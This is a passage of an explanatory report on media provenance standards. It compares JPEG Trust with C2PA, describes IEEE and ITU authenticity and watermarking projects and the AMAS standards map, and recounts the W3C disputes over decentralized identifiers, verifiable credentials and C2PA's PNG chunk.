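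A newspaper might accept AI retouching at the edge of a frame if its own system signed the result, while a photography competition might accept none. If each wrote its own profile, a photo retouched this way would pass the newspaper's and fail the competition's, with no fault in the software. ISO/IEC intend this because they hold that no single model of trust fits every use. But two systems can then read a record identically and still give readers opposite results, and a reader would have to know whose profile each one used to judge which is right.

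The second edition also lets creators record attribution and usage rights. For identity, it borrows from Creator Assertions, the companion to C2PA's specification. An annex on threats, blunter than anything in C2PA's material, advises treating files as untrustworthy if people shared them through applications that strip metadata. Applied literally, this advice would class many authentic photos on social media as untrustworthy. The annex is informative, ISO's term for non-binding.

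### Rivals or layers

JPEG Trust is built on C2PA's format, and the container that holds its records must carry the label "c2pa". JPEG Trust uses the term "trust record" for C2PA's "manifest store", and the ISO/IEC draft includes a table matching such terms. Unless the draft specifies otherwise, the two formats' data structures are interchangeable. JPEG Trust adds a special first manifest that contains only the compulsory assertions, and rules for embedding records in further JPEG formats such as JPEG 2000. C2PA's specification covers neither, so a tool built only to C2PA's rules might not find the record in a JPEG 2000 file. A JPEG Trust tool, however, should read a C2PA photo with little difficulty.

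The second edition of ISO/IEC 21617-1 directly cites version 2.1 of the C2PA specification as a document that implementers must follow, so it does not depend on the completion of ISO 22144. An official who wants an ISO standard for provenance can therefore already cite ISO/IEC 21617-1, which includes much of C2PA's work by reference. However, version 2.1 dates from September 2024, and C2PA had issued three more versions by the end of July 2026.

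The leaders of the JPEG group present their standard as an alternative on governance. *SC 29 Business Plan 2025* (Sullivan, 2025) quotes the group's convenor, Touradj Ebrahimi, as promising specifications governed by the whole international community and not by "a small number of companies or countries". He does not name C2PA, but the companies he means are very likely its members. National bodies control the profiles, the reports and the rights assertions, but not the underlying C2PA text. If C2PA changed that text in a way they disliked, they could either follow or stay on the old version and lose compatibility. Sullivan, who chairs SC 29 and has a Dolby email address, describes the collaboration with C2PA as successful and the result as fully interoperable.

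The two could still compete in some areas. Several SC 29 groups, one of them jointly with the ITU, are developing signed authentication data for video and audio streams, and C2PA added live video to its own specification in December 2025. Part 3 of JPEG Trust will include specific watermarking tools, while C2PA already uses watermarks to find lost manifests. Each overlap could lead to a shared method, or a broadcaster could have to support two.

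Conflicting vocabulary is a smaller worry. ISO's *Information technology — Authenticity for Media* describes ISO/IEC 26080-1 as a set of definitions for media authenticity, forgery and anti-counterfeiting methods. JPEG Trust already defines 46 terms, 11 of them taken from C2PA. Its definition of "manipulated" media requires an intention to mislead, so the photo from which the newspaper removed a passer-by would be "modified" but perhaps not "manipulated". If ISO/IEC 26080-1 distinguishes these terms in another way, two ISO/IEC standards could describe the same photo differently.

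### SC 29's own account of delay

In his business plan for SC 29, Sullivan is unusually frank about why his committee's standards arrive late or go unused. The plan covers all of the committee's work, most of it on compression, so not every complaint applies equally to provenance.

The most relevant complaint is that editing has sometimes delayed publication by up to a year after the experts agreed on a text, while editors resolved minor points. House style can force changes to parts of an old standard that nobody meant to revise, which risks introducing technical errors. Publishing also strips out automatic numbering and cross-references, so the next revision starts without them. C2PA has published a new version roughly every seven or eight months since September 2024, so a year of editing can leave an ISO text based on its work at least one version further behind. JPEG Trust's second edition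 may be a mild case of this delay. Voting on its draft closed on 30 December 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 21617-1*, and six months later the text was complete but apparently unpublished. From October 2026 committees may appoint a project editor for each standard, which could help with drafting but would not change what happens after a text leaves the committee.

Price is another problem. Sullivan points out that the ITU, the W3C and several other bodies give their standards away, and he fears that experts will take their work there. ISO's process does allow some free access. Greece's standards body, for example, put the full draft of JPEG Trust's second edition online for free during the national consultation. But developers need the finished standard, which costs money.

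Sullivan reports that companies have hesitated to adopt some recent SC 29 standards because the patent licences looked expensive and complicated, and that consortia offering royalty-free terms have benefited. His example in video is the Alliance for Open Media, which produced the AV1 format and, like C2PA, is a project of the Joint Development Foundation. In provenance, SC 29 has chosen to build on a consortium's work rather than compete with it. When the draft second edition of JPEG Trust came out in August 2025, ISO and the IEC had not been notified of any patents that implementing it might require. Patents may be more of a problem for watermarking, which relies on specific techniques that companies could own.

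Sullivan also warns that a few makers of high-volume products can decide whether a standard succeeds. Interest that builds while experts write a standard can vanish once those companies choose something else, so he recommends involving them early. C2PA has done that better than ISO could, with Google, Microsoft, Sony and Adobe on its steering committee. JPEG Trust therefore inherits a format that large companies already use. Its profiles and reports don't have that advantage, and if phone and browser makers ignore them, the part of JPEG Trust that national bodies control will have little effect on readers.

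JPEG was an independent group before it became an ordinary ISO working group. Ecma International's *IS presentation to JTC1SC29WG1 regarding JPEG25 celebration* describes what the group lost in the change: its own patent policy, its quick and informal methods, and its company membership, which was replaced by national bodies. The presentation also criticizes the "red tape" and long delays. This is a veteran's view at an anniversary, and the JPEG format did well enough afterwards. But this history helps explain why C2PA sent ISO a copy of its specification and kept control of the working group, the patent rules and the next version.

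## IEEE, ITU and the attempt to coordinate standards bodies

JPEG built its trust standard around C2PA's format, but the IEEE and the ITU have their own projects on media authenticity, several of which started from different problems, such as disclosing chatbots or tracing leaked documents. In 2024 ISO, the IEC and the ITU set up a joint forum to keep track of this work. It has published a map of 34 standards and related documents, but it cannot make anyone merge or drop a project.

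### How the IEEE makes a standard

The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) runs the process. A committee from one of the IEEE's technical societies first asks the association's standards board to authorise a project with a defined scope. Unfinished projects carry a P before their number. A working group then writes the draft. Its members are either individuals or "entities", which include companies, government agencies and universities. Entities must pay for membership to take part, according to IEEE SA's *The Entity Standards Development Process FAQs*, while individuals need not. A comparison on the trade site Megaproject puts the minimum size of a working group at ten individuals or three entities.

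A separate balloting group has the deciding vote. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, interested parties can join the group by paying for voting rights before the ballot opens. Members classify themselves in categories such as producer, user or general interest, and no category may have more than a third of the places. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and abstentions must make up less than 30% of the returned ballots. At least 75% of the remaining votes must be in favour. A vote against counts only if the voter explains it in a comment.

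Suppose a balloting group has 40 members and 32 respond, with 19 in favour, seven against and six abstaining. The draft fails with 19 of 26 votes, or 73%, if all seven opponents give reasons, but passes with 19 of 25, or 76%, if one of them gives none.

The working group must try to resolve every reasoned objection. If the group changes the draft's substance or some objections remain, it votes again and sees the full text of each unresolved objection with the objector's name. Once a draft has 75% support, the group may set aside comments that do not concern changed passages or unresolved objections. A minority can therefore delay but not easily reopen a draft. A review committee advises the standards board, which makes the final decision.

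C2PA has no equivalent of the one-third cap, and AI companies hold a majority on its steering committee. The cap is weaker than it looks, though, because voters choose their own category. A company that sells AI image tools could plausibly call itself a user of a labelling standard.

### Three IEEE projects

IEEE 3152 sets out ways to tell people whether they are dealing with a human, a machine or a mixture. The IEEE Computer Society's Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee sponsored it, and the standards board approved it on 11 December 2024 (IEEE SA, *IEEE Approved Draft Standard for Transparent Human and Machine Agency Identification*, 2024). The 42-page text went on sale in May 2025 for $72. It covers only how to declare what someone is talking to or looking at, not how to detect it.

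Watson (2025), the working group's chair, writes in *IEEE 3152* that the standard covers five cases: an unaltered human, an autonomous AI system, a hybrid under human oversight, a human whose actions an AI steers, and media that AI has significantly altered. The marks can be icons, spoken notices or metadata tags, and Watson writes that the tags work with C2PA's format.

If a bank's phone line and a health app both used these marks, their customers would have to learn them only once. The standard might help less with pictures. Watson's last case covers both synthetic and deepfaked media, so a picture of an invented flood would belong there. Whether the newspaper's flood photo with one passer-by removed also belongs there depends on what "significantly" means. Watson reports that AI organisations and media outlets are experimenting with or piloting such marks, but doesn't name any of these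 organisations or outlets. No product is publicly known to use the standard.

IEEE 3361 is a method for testing how well invisible watermarks survive damage and attack. According to IEEE SA, the board authorised the project in March 2023, the Computer Society's Cybersecurity and Privacy Standards Committee sponsored it, and the Data Leakage Tracing Working Group wrote the standard. The group's name suggests more interest in finding out who leaked a document than in labelling AI images. The map from July 2025 lists the standard as a draft, but IEEE (2025) published it on 8 August 2025. The standard describes attacks, sets robustness requirements and defines measurements and test cases for images, video, audio and documents.

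A buyer could use the tests to compare two companies' watermarks fairly. The tests would not enable one company's decoder to read the other's watermark, because each company could pass using its own secret method. No company appears to have announced a product tested to the standard.

P3429 is the least advanced of the three, and it does not yet give products anything to comply with. IEEE SA's *Recommended Practices for Levels of Artificial Intelligence Generated Content Technologies* lists it as an active project, authorised on 6 December 2023 under the same AI committee as IEEE 3152. It would give developers a common scale of levels for the technology that generates content. The IEEE's description leaves open whether the levels rank how much of a picture AI made or how capable the AI is. Only the first would tell a reader much about the flood photo.

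### The collaboration and its map

On 31 May 2024 the ITU held a workshop on deepfakes and watermarking at AI for Good, its annual summit in Geneva. The participants concluded that provenance systems could not interoperate without common standards. The ITU's *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI* (2024) records their decision to set up what became the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS). The ITU convenes AMAS under the World Standards Cooperation, its existing partnership with ISO and the IEC.

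Alessandra Sala, of the stock-photo company Shutterstock, chairs AMAS. Her *Standards and policy considerations for multimedia authenticity* (2025) lists participants including C2PA, Adobe, Microsoft, WITNESS and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's protocols. It also lists CAICT, which Biometric Update's *UN initiative unites standards bodies to tackle global deepfake threat* describes as a research institute run by China's industry ministry. Sala does not mention the IEEE, although three of its projects are on the map.

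AMAS released the map in July 2025 with a policy paper that gives regulators checklists and advises them to consider certifying media authentication tools against international standards. The map's 34 entries fall into five clusters: content provenance, trust and authenticity, asset identifiers (codes that identify a work), rights declarations, and watermarking. Each entry has a short description, a status and usually a link, and charts show which clusters and types of media it covers. Officials unfamiliar with JPEG Trust or IEEE 3152 could quickly find both in the map. The Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards* is a bilingual edition.

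The details are less reliable. The map lists P3429 as published in 2023, but that is the year the IEEE authorised it. One entry listed as a standard is a 2012 review of watermarking requirements for medical images. Eight entries end with the same sentence about content that people can easily identify and retrieve, including the entry for the IEEE's watermark test, where it is irrelevant. The secretariats of ISO, the IEC and the ITU prepared the text and state in a disclaimer that it has not gone through any of the bodies' formal approval processes.

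Sala presents the map as showing where the gaps are, but it does not list any. Its conclusion comes closest, naming decentralised technologies for managing provenance and new watermarks for synthetic media as promising areas for work. It also calls for harmonising overlapping standards but does not identify them. The map also omits China's labelling standard, despite CAICT's participation.

### Watermarks, signed video and a missing rule

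The overlap is easiest to find in watermarking. JPEG is writing Part 3 of JPEG Trust on image watermarks, the ITU's security study group is writing guidelines for watermarking images and video, and the IEEE's robustness test covers both. JPEG could choose the techniques, the ITU could explain how to apply them and the IEEE could test the results, but nobody has announced such a division of labour, and the three projects have gone ahead separately since the map came out.

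Each group can therefore settle the same questions differently. JPEG (2025) has already published its own terms and requirements for Part 3. If JPEG and the IEEE set different thresholds for surviving compression, the same watermark could pass one test and fail the other. The ITU's draft, *Implementation guidelines for digital watermarking* (2025), is harder to compare because it is restricted to ITU members. In December 2025 it was up for "determination", the step at which a study group judges a text ready for consultation with governments.

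The ITU's multimedia study group is drafting H.MMAUTH, a way for governments, companies and news organisations to sign video streams. The viewer's software gets the public key separately, for example from a trust centre, whereas C2PA software relies on the C2PA trust list. If a television station signed a live broadcast with H.MMAUTH, a player built only for C2PA would find no manifest. Even if the player were updated to read the signature, it would have no basis for accepting a key from a trust centre outside its trust list.

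The same ITU group is working with SC 29, JPEG's parent committee, on H.274, which will carry authenticity messages inside compressed video. H.274 and H.MMAUTH may complement each other. But the map's chart lists both only under trust and authenticity, so a reader who looked up content provenance would find C2PA's format and miss the two ITU projects that overlap with it.

The standards on the map also leave a gap that is hard to see from its five clusters. Several entries offer a way to vouch for a source, including C2PA's format, H.MMAUTH and Originator Profile, a scheme for web pages. As the map describes them, none sets out when one scheme should accept a signer that another has approved. Until someone writes that rule, each new signing standard adds another set of signers that the reader's software may not recognise. The map also has no entry mainly about what a social media site should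 do with a provenance record when it recompresses a picture.

### What AMAS can do without binding anyone

ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) describes the map as a living document that AMAS will update. In June 2026 the AMAS reports page still listed only the two papers from July 2025.

AMAS has put more visible effort into a programme for young researchers, which Sala described in *From deepfakes to digital trust* shortly before the July 2026 summit. One team built AMITO, a tool on WhatsApp and Telegram. Users forward a suspicious picture or video, and the tool examines its provenance data, looks for signs of manipulation and explains the evidence in plain language. Another team made an interactive map of national laws on AI-generated content and hopes to add a "compliance passport", a machine-readable record based on C2PA's format that would travel with a file across borders.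 Using an existing format is sensible, but laws can change after someone signs a file, so the software would still have to look up the current rules. These projects may well help the public, but none of them reconciles two standards.

WITNESS, a participant in AMAS, co-hosted a separate meeting in Geneva on 8 July 2026, the day before the AMAS session at the summit. According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026), the meeting brought together governments, humanitarian organisations, news media and standards bodies to look for a shared agenda.

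Standards bodies sometimes commit to a common text, which avoids rival versions. JPEG and the ITU's multimedia group jointly developed JPEG XE, a format for cameras that record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. Pinheiro (2026) reports in *JPEG Column* that JPEG issued the final text in July 2026 and that ISO/IEC and the ITU will publish it as twin standards.

JPEG Trust could have taken the same route, but JPEG has reported that the ITU showed too little interest in developing it jointly. This is JPEG's account, and timing may have played a part. JPEG sent the ITU's multimedia group a statement on JPEG Trust for its April 2024 meeting, but only for information (ISO/IEC JTC1/SC29/WG1, *LS on JPEG Trust*, 2024). The vote on the draft of the first edition closed that July (ISO/IEC JTC 1, *SC 29 Business Plan 2024*, 2024), so little was left to develop together. JPEG may have approached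 the ITU earlier without success.

A standards body can also adopt another's finished text. When the IEEE does this, its rules require it to leave the original unchanged and put any changes of its own in the front matter or an annex. IEEE SA adopted *IEEE 3309-2026* (2026) from MPAI, a group that writes standards for AI-based media coding. The standard covers how to test methods for tracing a neural network after someone has modified it. Adoption can stall too, as it has with ISO 22144.

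AMAS depends on its participants choosing one of these routes, and they often have reasons not to. A group that hands its watermark project to another body gives up control of it. Exchanging information takes very little effort by comparison, so participants can do it indefinitely without settling anything. AMAS still lets C2PA and WITNESS talk to a Chinese state institute without having to agree on a text, and a working group that checks the map before starting a project may avoid accidentally duplicating one.

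AMAS could make the map more useful without any new powers. In the next edition, it could name each overlap, ask the groups involved whether they will merge their work, adopt another group's standard or continue separately, and publish their answers. A group could still refuse, but it would have to do so publicly and give officials a reason.

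## W3C credentials and the objections of the browser makers

A member of the W3C, the web standards consortium, can formally object to a proposed standard it thinks is a mistake. If nobody can persuade the member to withdraw the objection, the W3C has to rule on it and publish the outcome. Participants in AMAS, by contrast, can leave a disagreement unanswered indefinitely.

In 2021 the browser makers Google, Apple and Mozilla objected to a proposed W3C standard for digital identifiers, which could help a reader's software identify who signed a photo. The W3C approved the standard anyway, but by the summer of 2026 it had still not standardised the part they said was missing.

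### How an objection reaches a ruling

A W3C standard starts as a Working Draft, which does not imply that anyone has agreed to it. The draft can become a Candidate Recommendation once the working group thinks it is complete and has asked specialists in areas such as privacy and security to review it. According to W3C's *DIDWG TPAC 2019 Sessions* (2019), the group must then meet the implementation requirements it has set, usually two independent implementations of every feature. The finished standard is called a Recommendation.

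The Advisory Committee, which has one representative from each W3C member, also reviews the text. It used to do so at a separate stage, the Proposed Recommendation, but PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates* reports that the review now takes place while the text is a Candidate Recommendation.

Until June 2023 the W3C's Director, Tim Berners-Lee, ruled on formal objections, though a deputy often acted for him. A Council now does this. It consists of the W3C's chief executive and the members of two committees, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group (TAG). W3C staff look for a compromise first. Under the 2023 rules, which Andrieu (2023) quotes in his own objection, they have 90 days to start forming a Council, which should then meet within another 45. An objector could wait four and a half months before the Council starts work.

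W3C lists ten completed cases under the new system. The Council overruled the objectors in five. It upheld an objection in one, which concerned a plan to declare obsolete an old standard for making phones vibrate. In three cases everyone eligible to sit on the Council accepted the staff's recommendation or gave up their seat, and in one the members left the decision to the chief executive.

A single W3C member can easily object to a text, which can delay it and force a ruling, but the member can't stop the text on its own, and winning the ruling is hard. At C2PA, by contrast, three of the eleven steering members can block a proposal without explaining why.

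### A press council and a flood photo

A verifiable credential is a signed statement about a person or organisation that others can check. Suppose a national press council wants to help readers recognise accredited newsrooms. It looks into the newspaper that published the flood photo and writes a short digital document. The document contains identifiers for the council and the newspaper, the statement that the newspaper is accredited, an expiry date and a web address where anyone can check whether the council has withdrawn the accreditation. The council signs the document and is therefore called the issuer.

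The newspaper is the holder. It keeps the credential and can show it to anyone without asking the council each time. When it publishes the photo, it signs the picture with its own key and supplies the credential too. (C2PA's format once had a place for such credentials inside a manifest, as C2PA described in an earlier version of its specification.)

The reader's software is the verifier. It checks that the newspaper's key signed the photo, that the credential is about the owner of the same key, that the council signed the credential, and that the accreditation is still in force. The software must also determine whether to trust the press council. The credential cannot establish this, because a fake council could issue technically valid credentials to fake newspapers.

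The checks only work if the software can find the right keys. If the council's credential identified the newspaper by its public key, the newspaper would need a new credential whenever it changed keys. A decentralized identifier (DID) avoids this because it can stay the same when the keys change. Software called a resolver uses the DID, such as `did:web:floodnews.example`, to fetch a DID document that lists the newspaper's current keys. According to *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2022), whoever controls a DID can prove that they control it without anyone else's permission.

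The middle part of the DID, here "web", names its method, which is a set of rules for creating, finding and updating DID documents. With did:web, the resolver downloads the document from the website named in the identifier. With did:key, the identifier contains the public key, so there is nothing to download, but the holder can never change the key. Other methods store the information on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.

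If the newspaper used a blockchain method and the reader's software supported only did:web, the software could not find the newspaper's key. The reader could not verify the photo's provenance, even if the photo, the credential and both signatures were valid.

### What the browser makers objected to

The DID 1.0 standard defined the form of the identifier and the contents of the DID document, but did not define any DID methods. By September 2021 it was a Proposed Recommendation, and Google, Apple and Mozilla objected to it during the members' review. Reed and Sabadello reproduce the objections in *14C/ Formal Objections on the DID Spec*, their notes from a conference session on the dispute.

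Google argued that nobody could judge the standard's effect on the web without also reviewing the methods. It pointed out that the original standard for web addresses had defined both the general syntax and ten schemes, such as http and ftp. It wanted the W3C to wait until at least three methods were ready to become standards too.

Another objection is headed "Anonymous" but is almost certainly Apple's, since the notes list only three objectors and attribute the other two objections. The objector asked for at least one method that would work "out of the box" in every implementation.

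Mozilla, which objected most strongly, counted more than 50 DID methods in the W3C's registry and said that none had interoperable implementations. In its view, this showed that developers had more to gain from inventing a method than from supporting somebody else's. It contrasted DIDs with web images, for which several formats already worked across browsers before anyone standardised the HTML image tag. Mozilla doubted that the specification could be fixed and wanted the W3C to return it to Working Draft.

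Google and Mozilla also complained about the existing methods. One, did:ccp, depended on a single server, which seemed to defeat the purpose of a decentralised identifier. Others relied on "proof of work" blockchains, in which computers use large amounts of electricity competing to solve puzzles. Mozilla wanted the W3C to block such systems wherever it could.

Microsoft, the other large browser maker, supported publication. But it too wanted the group to define a method that every implementation would have to support, and it recommended a simpler data format. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory asked for an energy assessment of each method.

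### The defenders' case

Sporny (2021), an editor of the standard and head of the company Digital Bazaar, answered the objectors shortly before they met the working group. He said the registry held 112 methods, and developers had submitted implementations of 47 of them to a test suite covering 137 features. The vast majority passed the tests for every feature they had implemented. He considered this practical interoperability because the 47 methods described keys and identifiers in the same way.

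Sporny also compared DID methods with the schemes at the start of web addresses. He argued that nobody worried about the 346 registered schemes because people had settled on a few, such as https. He expected the market to choose among DID methods too, and saw developers already favouring did:key and did:web.

His procedural argument was stronger. The group had not defined methods because W3C members had opposed including them when negotiating its charter, so the objectors were asking for work that the group had no permission to do. Google later acknowledged that in the 2019 charter review it had not responded, Apple had abstained, and Mozilla had opposed the charter but had not formally objected because it lacked the time to argue the case.

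Le Hégaret, a W3C staff member, published these details in *Report for the DiD Formal Objections* (2022), along with Google's other corrections to a staff report on the dispute. Google argued that the 112 methods should be compared with the roughly 15 schemes that people had defined or imagined when the Internet Engineering Task Force first standardised web addresses, because the 346 schemes had accumulated over nearly 30 years. Le Hégaret agreed to change the report. Google also argued that DID products that worked together always seemed to use did:key or did:web, and that nobody could build interoperable products from the DID standard alone.

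Google was right about the engineering. The tests showed that 47 methods produced documents with the same structure, but a reader's software also has to obtain the document, and the standard did not explain how to do that for any method. The working group could fairly complain about the timing of the objections because, according to Reed and Sabadello's notes, none of the objectors had filed issues or actively contributed while the group was writing the text.

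Reed, another editor, wrote that the objections reflected misunderstandings and had shaken his company's confidence in the W3C. Others in the conference session accused the browser makers of protecting their businesses. One participant warned against guessing at motives and said it was no coincidence that so many important companies saw a serious problem. There is no good evidence either way about the browser makers' motives, and the technical argument doesn't depend on them.

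Sporny worried more specifically that employees of an objecting company could sit on the Council, which the W3C was then trying out, and judge their own company's objection. The W3C's practice since then partly addresses this, because members can give up their seats in such cases and the Council can dismiss them.

### The ruling and its loose end

W3C's *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0* (2022) records that the Director overruled all three objections on 30 June 2022. DID 1.0 became a Recommendation on 19 July, and W3C (2022) announced it as a way for people to control their online information. But in a concession to the objectors, Ralph Swick, acting for Berners-Lee, wrote in the ruling that the working group "should address and deliver proposed standard DID method(s)" in its next period. It took nearly two years to settle whether "should" meant "must".

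The group's chairs treated the ruling as authority to include methods in the next charter. Joe Andrieu, who edits the group's guide to evaluating methods, opposed this because he thought a W3C standard for a few methods would undermine a system meant to let people choose their own. By his account, at least five people objected when the group first discussed the charter, and the chairs then merged the change without telling the group. Andrieu was a party to the dispute, but the staff also accepted that there was no consensus. In a mid-2023 survey, 40 participants favoured sending the charter to the members for review and six opposed it.

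Andrieu objected formally in September 2023, and others joined him. He reported that the browser makers' representatives had seemed open to having the group instead standardise resolution (the general procedure for turning a DID into a document) but not methods. The W3C adopted roughly that plan. When the members raised no objections to the new charter in April 2024, Le Hégaret (2024) declared the earlier objection resolved.

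W3C's *Decentralized Identifier Working Group Charter* (2024) leaves methods out, but its test for finishing the resolution standard addresses part of Google's complaint. The independent implementations must support at least two openly specified methods, and at least two implementations must interoperate on each method. The group can meet this test with methods that another organisation maintains.

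### Still no standard method

A separate working group was supposed to write the method standards. W3C explained that the existing group did not want to write them too, because it might seem to be ranking the methods. Under the proposed charter, the new group would standardise at least one method of each of three kinds: identifiers that need no registry, such as did:key; identifiers that use web technology; and fully decentralised identifiers. The charter left out blockchain methods that do not follow the principles of web architecture. According to the minutes in W3C's *Decentralized Identifier Working Group* (2025), Sporny expected objections if it included them and wanted some early successes first.

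The registry had more than 200 methods when participants discussed the charter in November 2025. W3C's *DID Methods WG Charter Discussion* (2025) shows that Andrieu was considering another formal objection. His strongest criticism was that did:web identifiers depend on domain names, which a registrar can take away, so he did not think they could count as decentralised. He also disliked the idea of choosing methods by vote and said people had already offered to support his method if he supported theirs.

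Another weakness of did:web for provenance is that the newspaper's website shows only the current DID document. If a reader checks the flood photo ten years after the newspaper signed it, and the newspaper has removed the old key, the check fails. One candidate for the web-based kind, did:webvh, adds a signed history of earlier versions to solve this problem. It still had to compete with other candidates for a place in a group that had not yet been formed.

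That December the proposal was stuck because one of the proposed chairs was unavailable, according to Champin (2025), the responsible staff member, who asked for a volunteer from a W3C member organisation. The following April, W3C's *DRAFT DID Methods Working Group Charter* named two chairs but still had "TBD" for the start date.

Meanwhile the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, has been compiling its own shortlist of DID methods. Its volunteers have put methods through a 13-step process since April 2025, and the foundation's *Two Blockchain-based Recommended DID Methods* (2026) added did:ethr and did:cid in October. Mozilla's complaint about electricity no longer applies to did:ethr, because Ethereum, the blockchain it uses, stopped using proof of work in September 2022. The recommendations give developers some guidance about which methods are mature, but they don't oblige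 any software to support those methods.

Work on the core standard has resumed. PPC Land's *W3C pushes DIDs v1.1 to implementations* (2026) dates the Candidate Recommendation of DID 1.1 to 5 March 2026, and the standard was still at that stage in July. DID Resolution reached the same stage on 6 August, according to PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026). The W3C had extended the group's charter by six months, to 28 October 2026, which left less than two months after the 3 September comment deadline to show that the resolution standard worked. A W3C (2026) meeting log records that in July Andrieu proposed turning the guide to evaluating methods into a formal registry, which others could keep updating after the group closed.

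### Two ways to sign the same credential

Verifiable credentials became a W3C standard earlier and with less trouble than DIDs. Version 1.0 became a Recommendation in November 2019 and version 1.1, a modest revision, in March 2022. The standard met less trouble partly because it covered so little. Writing apparently about version 1.0, Burnett, who co-chaired the group, said that several companies had explicitly asked to keep the transport, storage and use of credentials out of scope. The press council and the newspaper could therefore agree on what a credential should contain and still have no standard way to send one.

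On 15 May 2025 the W3C published version 2.0 of Verifiable Credentials as seven Recommendations. They cover the data model, the ways to secure a credential, a list for checking whether an issuer has withdrawn one, and Controlled Identifiers. Controlled Identifiers takes the useful part of a DID document, its list of keys, and lets an ordinary web address identify that list. The press council could therefore issue credentials under its normal web address without choosing a DID method.

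The family has two ways of securing a credential because the participants did not settle on one.

- **Enveloping** uses JOSE and COSE, existing formats for signed data. The council's software converts the whole credential into a block of data, signs it and packs everything together. A verifier has to unpack it to read it. Developers like this approach because many programs that handle web logins already use JOSE.
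- **Data Integrity** leaves the credential readable and adds a proof inside it. Since two programs can write the same information with different spacing or in a different order, the software first converts the credential into a standard form, then hashes and signs that. This takes more work, but several issuers can add proofs to the same document.

A W3C credential needs at least one securing mechanism, but the data model does not specify which. If a press council uses Data Integrity and the reader's software supports only JOSE, verification fails even though both products follow the 2.0 standards. The browser makers saw the same weakness in DIDs, which had two hundred options rather than two.

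Neither choice is final, because quantum computers could eventually break the signatures in use today, and replacements tend to be much larger. The working group discussed this in April 2026, according to W3C's *VCWG Barcodes and Data Integrity 2026-04-21* (2026). The problem is worst for selective disclosure, which lets a holder show some statements in a credential and hide the rest. One solution under discussion is for the issuer to sign a list of hashes, each made from one statement combined with random data, so that one signature covers all the statements and the holder can still reveal them individually.

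### The driving licence gets there first

By then governments had their own format, a standard for mobile driving licences that ISO and the IEC published in 2021. A later part, ISO/IEC 18013-7, covers showing a licence online. Apple's and Google's phone wallets hold American state licences in this format. The EU's technical plan for national identity wallets uses the ISO format too, together with SD-JWT VC, a format from the Internet Engineering Task Force that does not follow the W3C's data model despite the "VC" in its name.

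The W3C is writing the Digital Credentials API, which lets a website request a credential from the user's wallet. Apple added the API to Safari in 2025 with support for only the ISO format, while Chrome let the website and the wallet choose the format. If a freelance photographer had her driving licence in the ISO format and her press card in the W3C format, a newspaper's upload page might be able to request both in Chrome but only the licence in Safari.

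In February 2026 someone also formally objected to the interface, complaining that the draft required implementers to follow an annex of ISO/IEC 18013-7, which people have to buy. The W3C normally wants its standards to depend only on documents that anyone can read for free. The objector also thought that if the W3C let the reference stand, it would lose one of its few chances to press ISO for free access.

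The W3C published the Council's decision in June (W3C, 2026). The Council agreed that paywalled references make a standard harder to review and implement, but unanimously overruled the objection. It reasoned that without the reference, browsers could not handle licences that governments were already issuing, and developers would fall back on less secure ways of passing a request from a website to a wallet app. It called this a narrow exception and advised the W3C to require future groups to explain what they would lose without such a reference, who would be unable to read it, and whether a free alternative existed. It also asked staff to keep pressing ISO to release the text. Marcos Cáceres, an editor of the interface, had given up his seat on the Council for this case.

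In 2021 the browser makers argued that the W3C should not approve a standard before the parts it relied on worked. In this case the licence format already worked, and the Council gave that more weight than the W3C's preference for free documents. An established format has a considerable advantage in this process, even when a rival W3C format costs less to read and is easier to review.

One new draft from the W3C's credentials group complements driving licences rather than competing with them. It describes how to add a signed credential to the existing barcode on a plastic licence, so that the credential covers data printed there. The group published its first drafts for this and for Data Integrity 1.1 in April 2026. Another project, to display credentials on paper or a screen, was due to finish in July 2026 under W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Working Group Charter* (2026).

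### C2PA's chunk in PNG

C2PA got what it wanted from a W3C group much faster. A PNG picture consists of chunks with four-letter names, in which capital and small letters have different meanings. C2PA puts its manifest store in a chunk called `caBX`. The small "c" means that a program may ignore the chunk and still show the picture. The small "a" marks the chunk as private, not part of the public standard. The capital "X" means that a program that does not recognise the chunk must drop it when changing the picture. If somebody crops a PNG copy of the flood photo in an old editor that follows this rule, the editor will discard the manifest instead of attaching it to a picture it no longer matches.

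On 21 August 2025, Alhassen (2025), a Google engineer, asked the PNG working group whether it had considered making C2PA's chunk an official part of the format. The chair, Chris Blume, liked the idea but preferred to leave it for the Fifth Edition because the Fourth was already behind schedule (W3C, *Embedding C2PA metadata in PNG*, 2025). In mid-September, the group asked him to find out how many files used the chunk (W3C, *PNG WG Meeting Minutes Sep 15th 2025*, 2025).

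The answer persuaded the group, though it is unclear how many PNGs contained the chunk. In the agenda for the next meeting, Blume (2025) wrote that AI systems seemed to have produced billions of them. W3C's *PNG WG Meeting Minutes* (2025) gives a more cautious estimate, that AI generators had made billions of images and "perhaps millions" of the chunks were in circulation. Nobody seems to have counted, but either number was large enough to make renaming the chunk impractical.

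On 29 September, 39 days after Alhassen's request, the group resolved to add `caBX` under its existing name. A public chunk would normally be named `cABX`, but the group had already made an exception for animated PNGs because they were in wide use (Blume, 2025). The group also decided to warn developers that a C2PA manifest can contain an old thumbnail, so someone who crops a face out of a picture might still publish the face in the thumbnail.

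Five people attended, including Alhassen and Adobe's Rosenthol, who had announced C2PA's version 2.2. Under the PNG group's charter, which the W3C renewed that November, such decisions are provisional until other members have had at least a week to respond. A concern about C2PA did come up in October, but W3C's *PNG WG Meeting Minutes* (2025) for that month attributed it mainly to a bug in one product, which has since been fixed.

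The group could act quickly because the decision required little of anyone. AI companies were already writing the chunk, and programs that ignored it could continue to do so. The group didn't have to decide whose signatures to accept or what the assertions meant. C2PA's specification was also free to read. At the same meeting, the group expected an ISO standard for high dynamic range pictures to remain behind a paywall and had to consider how to add the feature anyway. It might have had the same problem with the chunk if C2PA's text had been available only as ISO 22144.

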